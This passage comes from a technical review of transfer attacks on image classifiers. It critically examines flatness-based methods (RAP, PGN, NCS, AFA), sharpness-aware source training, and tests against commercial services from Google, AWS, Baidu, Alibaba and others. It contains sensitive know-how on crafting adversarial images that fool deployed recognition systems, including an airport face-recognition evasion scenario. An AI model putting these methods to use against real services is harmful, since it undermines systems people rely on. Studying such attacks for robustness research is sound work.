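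Attacks using the two logit-based losses fooled the source model only 57% of the time, which seems surprisingly low because Zhao and colleagues had reported perfect results on the source for both cross-entropy and the logit loss. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are more robust because of stronger data augmentation, and their default base attack uses momentum without random resizing. Either could explain the difference, so the benchmark doesn't show that the earlier rates were wrong.

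In the benchmark, success on the source was again a poor guide to transfer. Po+Trip hit the target on the source every time, while the logit loss often failed there, yet Po+Trip transferred only about a third as well to convolutional victims. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on internal features consistently beat attacks on logits. CFM's results fit this conclusion, but FFT, another feature-based method in the benchmark, averaged 11% success on the convolutional victims, below both logit-based losses.

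Targeted transfer from a convolutional network to transformers is now quite feasible, although the success rate varies a lot with the victim model. Visformer classified L2T's adversarial examples as the target class 94% of the time, Swin 84% and ViT 42%. With the logit loss, the rates were 25%, 11% and 2%, respectively.

Adversarial training still stops nearly all of these attacks. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark made the adversarially trained network choose the target at most 0.3% of the time. The exception, OPS, scored 45%, though it reached only 20% on an undefended VGG-16. The 45% may include all errors, not just those where the network chose the target, because it is close to the roughly 40% that nearly every untargeted attack scored on the defended network.

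## Keeping the example's whole neighbourhood misclassified

Since 2022, several attacks have searched for adversarial examples whose neighbours also have a high loss on the source model. Their designers say that these examples lie in a flat region, where the loss stays high when the pixels change a little. Of all the goals an attacker can set on the source model, this is the closest to seeking distance from the decision boundary, although the attacks don't quite achieve it.

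### From a misclassified ball to a distance

If the source model misclassifies every point within a distance $r$ of the adversarial example $x'$, then $x'$ is at least $r$ away from the region of the correct class. This is a lower bound on the distance, unlike the upper bound that a successful attack gives. If $r$ is larger than the gap between the source and target models' boundaries, the example should transfer.

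A high logit margin gives no such guarantee. Let $h(x')$ be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and suppose that the gradient of $h$ is never longer than $G$ within $r$ of the example. Then

$$\text{distance to the correct class} \geq \min\left(r, \frac{h(x')}{G}\right)$$

A margin of 20 with gradients of length up to 100 guarantees a distance of only 0.2, whereas a margin of 2 with gradients no longer than 1 guarantees a distance of 2, provided that $r$ is at least 2.

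The attacks use the training loss $J = -\log F_y$ instead of the margin, but the loss can also show whether the model classifies a point correctly. With 1,000 classes, a loss above 6.9 means that the correct class has a probability below 1/1,000, so some other class must rank higher. A loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so it must rank first. So if the lowest loss in a ball is above 6.9, the model misclassifies every point in the ball, and if it is below 0.69, the model classifies at least one point correctly.

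### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the worst point near the current example and try to make that point adversarial too. For an untargeted attack, their problem is

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_n} \; J(x' + n, y)$$

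The inner change $n$ is the reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which works against the attacker by lowering the loss. Each round of the attack has two parts:

1. Starting from $n = 0$, take several small steps along the sign of the gradient that lower the loss most, staying within $\epsilon_n$ of $x'$.
2. Compute the loss gradient at $x' + n$, move $x'$ itself one step along its sign to raise the loss, and clip $x'$ to the budget.

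In the targeted version, the attack lowers the loss for the chosen class, while the reverse perturbation raises it. Qin and colleagues also found that RAP slowed the attack at the start, when the example barely fooled the source model. Their "late start" version therefore runs 100 rounds without RAP, then 300 with it.

The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, without RAP and with its late-start version. The source model is ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget is 16 out of 255.

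| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, iterative | 79.2 → 91.9% | 78.0 → 92.9% | 34.6 → 57.2% |
| Untargeted, momentum | 85.8 → 96.1% | 82.4 → 94.5% | 50.3 → 77.4% |
| Untargeted, random resizing | 99.0 → 99.7% | 99.0 → 99.7% | 57.7 → 85.0% |
| Targeted, momentum | 6.3 → 29.6% | 2.2 → 20.6% | 0.1 → 2.4% |
| Targeted, momentum, resizing and smoothing | 74.9 → 88.5% | 62.8 → 81.5% | 10.9 → 33.2% |

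The gains were largest where transfer had been difficult but not nearly impossible. Against a vision transformer, the success rate of the combined attack in the last row rose from 28% to 43% when untargeted, but only from 0.4% to 1.7% when targeted. The gains also depended on the source model. With VGG-16 as the source, adding RAP to the plain iterative attack raised its success rate against ResNet-50 only from 53.7% to 54.2%.

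All the attacks ran for 400 rounds, but RAP needed more computation per round. With the default radius of 16/255 and inner steps of 2/255, a round with RAP requires eight extra gradients, so the late-start attack computes about seven times as many gradients as the ordinary one.

The default radius also makes it impossible for the whole ball to be misclassified. This radius equals the perturbation budget, so the ball around $x'$ always includes the original image, which the source model normally classifies correctly. The inner search may not find that image because it takes only a few gradient steps. RAP therefore strengthens the attack at nearby points where it is weak, but doesn't guarantee misclassification within any given distance. Larger radii still generally improved targeted transfer in the RAP experiments, though the gains became small on some victim models beyond a radius of 12 or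 16.

As evidence of flatness, Qin and colleagues plotted how the source model's loss changed as they moved the finished example in a random direction. The loss changed less with RAP than without it. But the loss along random directions is weak evidence about the nearest boundary.

### Penalising the gradient

A related approach tries to keep the loss gradient small around the example. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, assume that of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient in its neighbourhood will probably transfer better. Their attack, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), aims to solve

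$$\max_{x'} \Big[ J(x', y) - \lambda \max_{\|z - x'\| \leq \zeta} \|\nabla J(z, y)\|_2 \Big]$$

PGN's objective resembles the first-order distance estimate, but it subtracts the gradient's length instead of dividing by it, and it uses the loss instead of the margin. Rescaling the logits can therefore change the balance between the loss and the gradient-length penalty.

Finding the maximum gradient would take too much computation, so PGN samples 20 random neighbours in each round. At each neighbour it computes the gradient $g'$, takes a small step down the loss, and computes a second gradient $g^*$. It averages $g'$ and $g^*$ over the samples and uses the result in an ordinary momentum update. In a preliminary test with Inception v3 as the source, a simpler version with one random neighbour per round raised average success on seven victim models by 5.3 percentage points without momentum and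 7.2 with it.

Each pixel of a PGN neighbour can differ from the adversarial example by up to 48 levels out of 255, three times the maximum change the adversarial perturbation can make to a pixel (16 levels). The root-mean-square difference between a neighbour and the adversarial example is about 28 levels.

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combine the two ideas. Their attack, NCS, seeks a high average loss over random neighbours with a low standard deviation, after nudging each neighbour towards a weaker point. It reuses gradients from earlier rounds for the nudge, which halves the cost compared with PGN. (MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the 2026 benchmark, is a later version.)

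NCS provably reduces to RAP when it uses one sample and lets the nudge cover the whole neighbourhood. It reduces to PGN when there is no nudge and the neighbourhood is small, though PGN's default neighbourhood of 48 levels is hardly small.

### Deceptive flatness

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these attacks can stop on a small flat patch surrounded by sharp changes in the loss, which they call "deceptive flatness". An attack that samples gradients on the patch may miss the sharp changes, and the resulting example may work only on the source model.

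Their remedy combines two measures. In terms of the training loss, they are

$$\Psi_0(x') = \max_{\|z - x'\| \leq \xi} \big[ J(x') - J(z) \big], \qquad \Psi_1(x') = \xi \max_{\|z - x'\| \leq \xi} \|\nabla J(z)\|_2$$

Here $\Psi_0$ is the largest drop in loss within the ball, and $\Psi_1$ is the radius times the largest gradient. Adversarial flatness is a weighted average of the two, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

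$$\Psi(x') = \beta\, \Psi_0(x') + (1 - \beta)\, \Psi_1(x')$$

A smaller value means a flatter region.

These definitions show that deceptive flatness comes from the way attacks approximate $\Psi_1$. A loss can't fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest gradient along the way, so $\Psi_0$ can't exceed $\Psi_1$ in an ordinary Euclidean ball. If the true $\Psi_1$ is small, there is no sharp drop anywhere in the ball. A small estimate of $\Psi_1$ can be misleading only if the attack's samples miss the steep part or if the drop lies outside the radius.

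### What the bound can show

Zhang and colleagues also give an inequality that they present as a theoretical guarantee of transfer. Writing $J_s$ and $J_v$ for the losses of the source and the victim, it says that

$$\text{average of } J_v \text{ over the ball} \;\geq\; J_s(x') - \Psi(x') - D$$

where $D$ is the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses in the ball. The reasoning is short. By the definition of $\Psi$, the source's loss at every point in the ball is at least $J_s(x') - \Psi(x')$. The victim's loss can be lower than the source's by at most $D$, and averaging over the ball doesn't change the bound.

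Suppose the source's loss at the example is 12 and $\Psi$ is 3. If $D$ is 2, the victim's average loss in the ball is at least 7. If $D$ is 10, the bound is −1, which is useless to the attacker because the loss is never negative.

The attacker doesn't know $D$, because it depends on the victim, and so can't tell which case applies. $D$ also depends on the ball, so it can grow as the attack moves the example, and the attacker can't ignore it while making the region flatter. An attack that overfits the source model would probably end where $D$ is large.

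The inequality also concerns the average over the neighbours, not the example that the attacker sends to the victim. For the example itself, the appendix gives a simpler bound with no flatness term, $J_v(x') \geq J_s(x') - D$. With the numbers above and $D = 2$, the victim's loss at the example is at least 10, so the victim mislabels it however sharp the region is.

The bound doesn't support combining the two measures either. Since $\Psi_0$ is never larger than $\Psi_1$, the bound is tightest with $\Psi_0$ alone. The proof also assumes that the attack's change to the image has an $L_2$ length of at most $\xi$, but the attack changes each pixel independently by up to $\xi$. In a colour image 299 pixels across, the $L_2$ length can therefore be over 500 times $\xi$.

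The inequality implies that if the two models' losses are close throughout the ball, a high and flat loss on the source means a high average loss on the victim. Whether real models meet this condition has to be tested experimentally.

### The Adversarial Flatness Attack

The attack based on this idea, AFA, runs for ten rounds with 20 samples in each. For every sample, it does the following:

1. Draw a random neighbour within 48 levels per pixel and shift it slightly, using a running total of earlier samples' gradients, to make the samples more varied.
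2. Compute the gradient $g_0$ there, take a small step down the loss, and compute $g_1$.
3. From the same neighbour, step towards an area with steeper gradients and compute $g_2$. Then step down the loss again and compute $g_3$.
4. Combine the four gradients as

$$g_0 + \lambda\big[\beta(g_1 - g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3 - g_2)\big] + g_1 + g_2 + g_3$$

The attack averages these combinations over the samples and makes a momentum update. Zhang and colleagues added the last three terms because, without them, the total gradient changed sign after the seventh round and the attack transferred much less well.

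With the default values $\lambda = 0.0032$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the flatness term has almost no weight. The four gradients have weights of 0.9984, 1.0016, 0.9984 and 1.0016, so their combination is very nearly a plain sum. The sum $g_0 + g_1$ is the same as PGN's combination at its default setting, apart from a factor of two that the momentum formula removes. In practice, AFA is close to PGN with a second pair of gradients from a steeper point nearby.

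It did well in their tests, which used a budget of 16/255. The table shows untargeted success with Inception v3 as the source.

| Attack | Six ordinary convolutional victims | ViT-B/16 | Four adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 79% | 24% | 19% |
| NCS | 79% | 39% | 49% |
| PGN | 87% | 51% | 62% |
| AFA | 92% | 57% | 68% |

AFA's advantage over NCS is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues had reported an average of 89% for NCS on the same six ordinary victims, with the same stated settings, while the two papers' results for PGN are close. Against one of the adversarially trained victims, Inception-ResNet v2, they reported 51.9% for NCS, slightly above AFA's 50.9%. AFA also computes four gradients per sample, while NCS computes one.

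An ablation suggests where the improvement comes from. Averaged over six victims, momentum with 20 random neighbours per round succeeded 58.5% of the time. Adding the flatness procedure raised this to 67.5%, and adding the shifted samples raised it to 69.0%. The flatness procedure also increased the running time from 0.62 to 2.34 seconds, and the ablation doesn't include a version that spends the same time on more random neighbours. More neighbours might not have closed the gap, though, because AFA's success on ordinary victims improved only slowly beyond 13 samples.

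### Flatness in the source model's weights

Flatness can also refer to the source model's weights, which is a different property. For flatness around the input, the model is fixed and the pixels change. For flatness in the weights, the images are fixed and the weights change. The usual measure of sharpness in the weights $w$ is

$$\max_{\|e\|_2 \leq \rho} L(w + e) - L(w)$$

where $L$ is the loss on training images. No adversarial example appears in this formula, so it says nothing directly about how far one lies from the decision boundary.

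Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, used weight flatness to explain why a source model often produces more transferable examples if its training stops early. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten victims, transfer was highest between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first reduction. The sharpness of the loss in the weights fell abruptly at the same time, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

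Gubri and colleagues found that early stopping improved transferability just as much when the source or the victim had been trained on a dataset built to contain mainly fragile features, which small perturbations can easily disrupt. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that early stopping helps because networks learn robust features before fragile ones.

They then reduced sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM is much like RAP applied to weights. The table gives the average untargeted success rate across ten victim models, with a ResNet-50 source and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

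| How the source was trained | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ordinary training | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Early stopping | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Averaging weights from late in training | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with a large radius | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Early stopping improved transfer by 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on ImageNet, while SAM improved it by about 30 on both. SAM's best radius for transfer was 0.3, six times the usual value. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained this way was less accurate on ordinary images than one trained normally (67.9% compared with 69.8%), so better accuracy can't explain the improvement. Stronger weight decay, another form of regularisation, reduced transfer.

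The SAM results are better evidence than the timing of the peak, because many things change when the learning rate falls. They still don't prove that sharpness is the cause, since SAM may change the network in other ways, as Gubri and colleagues acknowledge.

They also combined the two kinds of flatness by using RAP with a SAM-trained source. On the ImageNet victims, RAP succeeded 26.2% of the time with an ordinary source and 56.2% with the SAM-trained one. Both rates are higher than those for the basic iterative attack in the table, so the two methods seem to add to each other. But momentum reached 26.8% and 59.6% with the same sources, even though it needs far less computation than RAP and has no explicit flatness goal.

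### Is it flatness that makes the examples transfer?

The evidence linking flatness to transfer comes mostly from attacks that are designed to find flat regions and that transfer well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical basis for the link remains under-explored. Their settings also raise a doubt about the penalty on uneven losses, because they give the standard deviation a weight of about 0.0006 relative to the average loss, and a larger weight made transfer worse.

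The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the ingredients. Two of its authors also designed PGN. The source model is ResNet-50 and the averages exclude it, as in the earlier table of untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Main ingredient | Seven ordinary victims | Five defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | Gradient penalty | 43% | 34% |
| RAP | Worst nearby point | 58% | 38% |
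| GRA | Averaging over neighbours | 72% | 57% |
| PGN | Averaging and gradient penalty | 76% | 58% |

Momentum alone scored 34% and 32%. GRA corrects its gradient using the average gradient of sampled neighbours, and takes smaller steps on pixels where the gradient keeps changing sign. It has no explicit gradient penalty, yet it came within four percentage points of PGN. GNP, which does penalise the gradient, gained much less. The attacks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that most of PGN's advantage comes from sampling the neighbourhood.

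A defender of flatness can reply that averaging gradients over neighbours is the same as climbing the neighbourhood's average loss, so GRA would also favour examples surrounded by other adversarial points, without a separate penalty. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim about flatness with one about average loss. The average can be high even if the loss is uneven, and a few correctly classified points very close to the example would hardly affect it.

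Another possible explanation for the results is that sampling neighbours removes noise specific to the source model, as Wu and colleagues suggested for their noisy copies. This would give the attack a better direction even if its examples ended up no further from the boundary.

Measuring distance could help to separate these explanations, but these papers plot the loss along random directions, and none appears to report how far its adversarial examples are from the source model's boundary. An experimenter could start a minimum-distance attack at each adversarial example and record the length of the shortest change it finds that restores the correct label. This length is only an upper bound on the distance, but it would allow a comparison of RAP or PGN examples with momentum examples that have the same perturbation length and a similar measured distance. If the RAP or PGN examples still transferred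 better, distance alone couldn't explain their advantage.

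## Unknown commercial models: does measured distance predict transfer?

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent adversarial images to four commercial image-recognition services (Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun) and looked for properties of the images that predicted success. An attacker doesn't know the architecture or training data of these models and can only guess at their full list of labels. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, the source and victim models had learned the same classes, often from the same images.

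### 36,000 images per task

Mao and colleagues used two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. For each task, they attacked 200 original images under 180 settings, each a combination of a source model and an attack, which produced 36,000 adversarial images.

Most of the settings used ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining on all of ImageNet, and trained on ordinary, augmented or adversarial data. These 18 source models and nine attacks give 162 settings. The other 18 settings are presumably the same nine attacks run on a VGG-16 and an Inception v3. The count of 162 matches the regression for the object task, which has 648 observations across four services. The regression for the gender task has 486 because Google doesn't offer gender classification.

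Scoring the object task was awkward because each service has its own labels and returns several at once. AWS labelled one photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. For each class and service, they read the labels that the service gave to the original images and picked out by hand those that fitted the class.
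2. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, whose scores tend to be lower.
3. They counted an adversarial image as misclassified if the service returned none of the accepted labels for its true class.
4. They counted it as matched if the service returned an accepted label for the wrong class that the source model had predicted.

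An image can be matched without being misclassified, since a service may return labels for both classes. The lists of accepted labels also included some broad categories, so if "sports" is accepted for a baseball, the image still counts as correct after "baseball" has disappeared. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the measured misclassification rate too low. But their definition also counts images that a service failed to recognise before the attack, which makes the rate too high as a measure of the attack's effect.

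The choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates between settings, and adding the choice of attack brought the total to about 90%. Differences between the source models explained very little. Pretraining the source lowered the misclassification rate by about two percentage points and raised the matching rate by about two. Mao and colleagues point out that one similarity score for each pair of models can't explain both changes, because a more similar source should raise both rates.

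### Confidence on the source model

For every adversarial image, Mao and colleagues computed the logit margin and the softmax margin on the source model. They divided each margin into five bins and used Bayes' rule to see how success varied across them:

$$P(\text{success} \mid m) = P(\text{success}) \cdot \frac{P(m \mid \text{success})}{P(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the bin that an example's margin falls in. If a bin holds 20% of all examples but 30% of the successful ones, examples in that bin succeed 1.5 times as often as examples overall.

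They then numbered the bins from one to five and fitted a straight line to each service's results, using a common slope but separate intercepts.

| Margin on the source | Slope per bin | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.005 | −0.005 to 0.015 | 0.303 |
| Softmax margin | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 0.002 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the softmax margin is a good measure of confidence for transfer attacks and that the logit margin isn't. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the two p-values make it seem. Five bins on four services give only 20 data points, however many images went into each bin, and the regression estimates five numbers from them. The interval for the logit margin also includes 0.010, the slope for the softmax margin, so the data are consistent with the two margins having about equally large effects.

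This test also pooled examples from many source networks, and logit margins depend on the scale of each network's scores. Transfer could therefore rise with the logit margin for every source network and still show no clear trend in the pooled data.

The softmax margin has a different problem. It's almost 1 for any confident example, so it may mainly separate the minimum-distance attacks from the maximum-confidence ones. Those two groups also differ greatly in perturbation length, so the trend may come from length rather than confidence.

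Mao and colleagues also raised kappa directly in the Carlini-Wagner attack, using four source models against AWS and Baidu. For one of the sources, raising kappa from 60 to 200 didn't improve transfer to AWS. The attack had a fixed number of iterations, and over the same range it produced roughly 25% fewer successful examples on the source. The remaining images were probably the easier ones, which should have raised the transfer rate if anything. The lack of improvement is therefore fairly good evidence that very large values of kappa don't help transfer here.

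It says less about moderate values. In Carlini and Wagner's own test on digits, transfer had already levelled off at a kappa of about 20, so a range that starts at 60 may lie entirely on the flat part of the curve. (Su and colleagues had found a slight benefit from kappa on ImageNet, and Mao and colleagues suspect that this came from the softmax margin rising along with the logit margin.)

### The size of the perturbation

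The perturbation's $L_2$ length predicted success much better than its $L_\infty$ norm did. On the cloud services, $L_2$ length had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while the $L_\infty$ norm's correlation was at most 0.41. Even that weaker correlation arose because the two norms are correlated with each other. When Mao and colleagues removed the part of the $L_\infty$ norm that $L_2$ length could account for, the remainder had a slightly negative association with success, between −0.04 and −0.07.

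The differences between the attacks fit this pattern. The following averages come from the regression coefficients for the object task, and they cover the ResNet sources and all four services:

| Attack | Average misclassification rate |
|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 22% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 21% |
| The iterative versions of these two attacks | 14% each |
| DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner with kappa at 0, and Szegedy and colleagues' attack | 9% each |

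The last three are minimum-distance attacks. Some of their 9% is probably the services' ordinary error. The one-step attacks transferred better than their iterative versions, although both had the same maximum change per pixel. One-step perturbations are longer in the $L_2$ norm, so they should transfer better if length matters.

A correlation across attacks can't show that perturbation length causes transfer, because the attacks differ in other ways. Mao and colleagues therefore tried perturbations made without using the gradient. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by exactly 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. They drew new patterns until one fooled the source model, for up to 1,000 attempts. These perturbations are as long as an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows.

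| Service | Average over the ResNet settings | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |

The random changes averaged 29% over the four services, compared with 21% for the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations are about equally long. Following the source's gradient seems to have given no advantage over random signs, although the comparison is rough because the random test may have used a different mix of source models. On the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested, however, a gradient step did far better than random noise of a similar size. Mao and colleagues' source models distinguished only ten classes, so their gradients may have been poorly aligned with those of the services.

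### Distance past the boundary or sheer size?

The random examples have very large perturbations, but they probably don't land far inside the wrong region, because they flip the source's label only after repeated attempts. They still fooled the services more often than most attacks did, which suggests that perturbation size explains much of the transfer and depth on the source explains little.

This reading needs caution because the experiment has no results for random patterns that failed to fool the source. If those patterns also misled Google 39% of the time, crossing the source's boundary was irrelevant, and the services were just bad at recognising noisy images. The crossing mattered if those patterns misled Google much less often than that.

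Keeping only the successful patterns may also select for fragile images. Different random patterns of this length have much the same effect on a given image, so the images for which a pattern succeeds within 1,000 attempts are mostly those that noise easily disrupts. If the published rates leave out the other images, they overstate the effect of random noise on a typical photograph.

Mao and colleagues had the data for a better test. They related success to the softmax margin and to $L_2$ length separately, so each relationship may partly reflect the other. A regression with both would show whether the margin still predicts success among perturbations of equal length. The margin would still be a proxy for distance from the boundary, which they didn't measure.

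Perturbation size can't fully explain transfer in general, since attacks on ImageNet networks with the same budget have had very different transfer rates. But a comparison that ignores size can easily mislead. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that success rate alone isn't a sound measure of transfer and that distortion has to be central to the evaluation. By this standard, a transfer attack from a randomly chosen source model can do far worse than an attack that queries the victim. They propose using a few queries to the victim to choose the best source.

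### Images that the source already misclassifies

Mao and colleagues also separated out the original images that the source model misclassified before any attack. Adversarial examples made from these images did at least as well as those made from the other images in every comparison, and usually better. Mao and colleagues suggest that the misclassified images are closer to the true division between the classes, so a perturbation is more likely to push them across other models' boundaries.

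An image that is ambiguous for the source model is often ambiguous for the victim too, so it lies close to both decision boundaries and the perturbation has less distance to cover. The overshoot needed for transfer can then be small or even zero, whatever the attack does on the source.

Ordinary errors may account for part of the advantage. If a ResNet has trouble classifying a photograph, Google's model may also misclassify it without any perturbation, and the scoring would count that error as a success. Ravikumar and colleagues excluded such images from their kappa test.

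### Can an attacker predict a single example?

A transfer rate describes many images, but some attackers have only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) that such an attacker can't rely on transfer. Their example is someone who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system unidentified. An 80% chance of success would not be enough, because failure could be disastrous.

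They argue that an example transfers only if the victim's boundary separates it from the original image. The position of that boundary depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and, for a neural network, the random starting weights. Where training data is sparse, training hardly changes the boundary that those weights produced. They conclude that an attacker, who may know the data and the algorithm but not the starting weights, can't know where the boundary lies near a particular example.

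This shows that the attacker can't be certain of the outcome. Katzir and Elovici go further and conclude that predicting it is practically impossible, and they ran four experiments to support this conclusion.

The first experiment used a source network trained on MNIST and 100 adversarial examples made from each of 1,000 images. The victims were 100 networks that differed from the source only in their starting weights. The second experiment repeated this on CIFAR-10 with 100 images and VGG-19 networks. Another experiment tested the MNIST examples on random forests, so the source and the victims were different kinds of model. The table shows, for untargeted attacks, the average share of the 100 victims that an example fooled and how much this share varied.

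| Victims | Average share fooled | Standard deviation, examples from one image | Standard deviation, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional networks | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 networks | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

In every row, examples made from the same image had fairly similar success, while those from different images varied much more. Katzir and Elovici take this as a sign that transfer is local and fragile. But it also means that success depends heavily on the choice of image, which an attacker could use.

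The CIFAR-10 figures point the same way. For numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.36, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.48. A value of 0.45 would mean that most examples fooled either nearly all of the victims or nearly none, and an attacker could tell the two kinds apart by training a few networks of their own. (This is hard to reconcile with their remark that near-perfect transfer was extremely rare, so the published figure may measure something slightly different.)

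The random forests support the argument better. The share of forests that an example fooled correlated at only 0.24 with the share of neural networks it fooled. Testing examples on one kind of model is therefore a poor way to predict how they will do on a very different kind.

In the remaining experiment, Katzir and Elovici attacked the same images with identical settings on two source networks that differed only in their starting weights, then compared the results on the 100 victims. For untargeted attacks, the outcomes matched 80% of the time, mostly because both examples failed. Excluding cases where neither example fooled any victim, they matched only 27% of the time. The choice of source therefore matters a great deal, but because the two sources produced different perturbations, the experiment doesn't show that the outcome for a finished example is unpredictable.

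All four experiments used examples from a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the source model's boundary, so the examples lay very close to it. The experiments are good evidence that shallow examples transfer unreliably, which the overshooting view also predicts, but they didn't test examples well past the boundary.

### Ranking examples with several models

Levy, Elovici and Mirsky (2022) partly answer that argument in *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples*. Elovici is an author of both papers. They accept that the attacker doesn't know the victim model and treat it as a random draw from all the models it could be. The attacker then wants the example most likely to fool such a model.

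To estimate that probability, the attacker makes each example on one source model and tests it on several other models of their own. Counting how many of them it fools is too coarse, because three models give only four possible scores and many examples tie. Levy and colleagues instead average how little probability the models give to the true class $y$:

$$S(x') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(1 - F^{(j)}_y(x')\big)$$

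Here $F^{(j)}_y$ is the softmax probability from the $j$th of the $k$ extra models. They used three, and the victim was never among them.

The ImageNet experiment used ten ResNet-50s that differed only in their starting weights. PGD examples picked at random fooled a victim about 20% of the time, while those with the highest scores fooled it nearly every time. The comparison covered 37,729 images that the victims had classified correctly before the attack.

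The published CIFAR-10 results are more detailed. The table shows the success rate of one-step attacks between ResNet-18s when the attacker uses only the top-ranked examples. The second column ranks examples by how much random noise disturbs the source model's confidence in the original image. The last column ranks them by their actual results on the victim, which gives the highest success rate any ranking could achieve.

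| Examples used | Sensitivity to noise on the source | Three extra models | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 images | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 20% | 88.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Top 40% | 79.8% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Top 60% | 71.1% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Top 80% | 62.3% | 69.0% | 69.4% |

Examples picked at random succeeded 55.5% of the time. An attacker with three extra models came within three percentage points of the best possible result in every row, even though each victim had its own starting weights. Individual outcomes are therefore quite predictable when the attacker can choose among many images.

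Ranking helps much less when the attacker must use one particular image. Levy and colleagues made five perturbations of each CIFAR-10 image and chose the one with the highest score. This raised success from 81% to 89%, and the best possible choice would have given 95%. When the victim compressed its inputs as JPEG files, ranking made almost no difference, with 35.7% success compared with 35.4% for a random choice. Success rose to 52% if the attacker knew about the compression and applied it before scoring.

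So most of the gain comes from finding vulnerable images. This fits the variation between images in Katzir and Elovici's experiments and Mao and colleagues' result for images that are hard to classify. Finding them doesn't help the person at the airport, who has to use their own face.

The ranking uses the confidence of models that played no part in making the example, so it also doesn't measure distance past the source's boundary. An example that exploits a peculiarity of the source gets a low score, however confidently the source misclassifies it. Levy and colleagues tried two rankings that needed only the source, but both used its response to the original image. They didn't rank examples by the source's confidence in the adversarial image, which would have tested directly whether distance past one model's boundary predicts transfer to another.

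*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the team's paper. The first version mostly used victims with the same architecture as the source. Levy and colleagues now gave the source, the extra models and the victim different architectures, with one exception for vision transformers, and added datasets of chest X-rays and road signs. The ranking stayed close to the best possible result and was nearly always right about the few top examples. The two rankings based on the source alone were useful in only 45 of 100 combinations, and then only for picking a single example. Levy and colleagues also state that no one can be certain whether a given example will transfer, so the two sides agree on that point.

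These victim models were research networks trained on the same datasets as the attacker's models. A commercial service with different training data and labels is less similar to the attacker's models, and the low correlation between neural networks and random forests suggests that measured distance may predict transfer poorly in such cases.

### Attacks on deployed services in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers include tests on commercial services. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) has the largest set of figures, from transfer attacks on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The table shows how often each service still gave a correct label.

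| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.3% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| Momentum | 44.8% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| RAP | 22.6% | 20.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% | 27.3% |
| GRA | 25.3% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |

Two of the services recognised fewer than half of the unaltered images, so a raw error rate would greatly exaggerate the effect of the attacks. Compared with the unaltered images, the momentum attack reduced the number of correct answers by about half on average, and GRA reduced it by about 60%.

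RAP and GRA, the two neighbourhood-based attacks, did better than momentum on three of the services, which is mild evidence that keeping an example's surroundings misclassified helps it transfer. On Huawei the order reversed, and the service classified nearly twice as many RAP examples correctly as momentum examples. An attacker couldn't have predicted this reversal from the source model.

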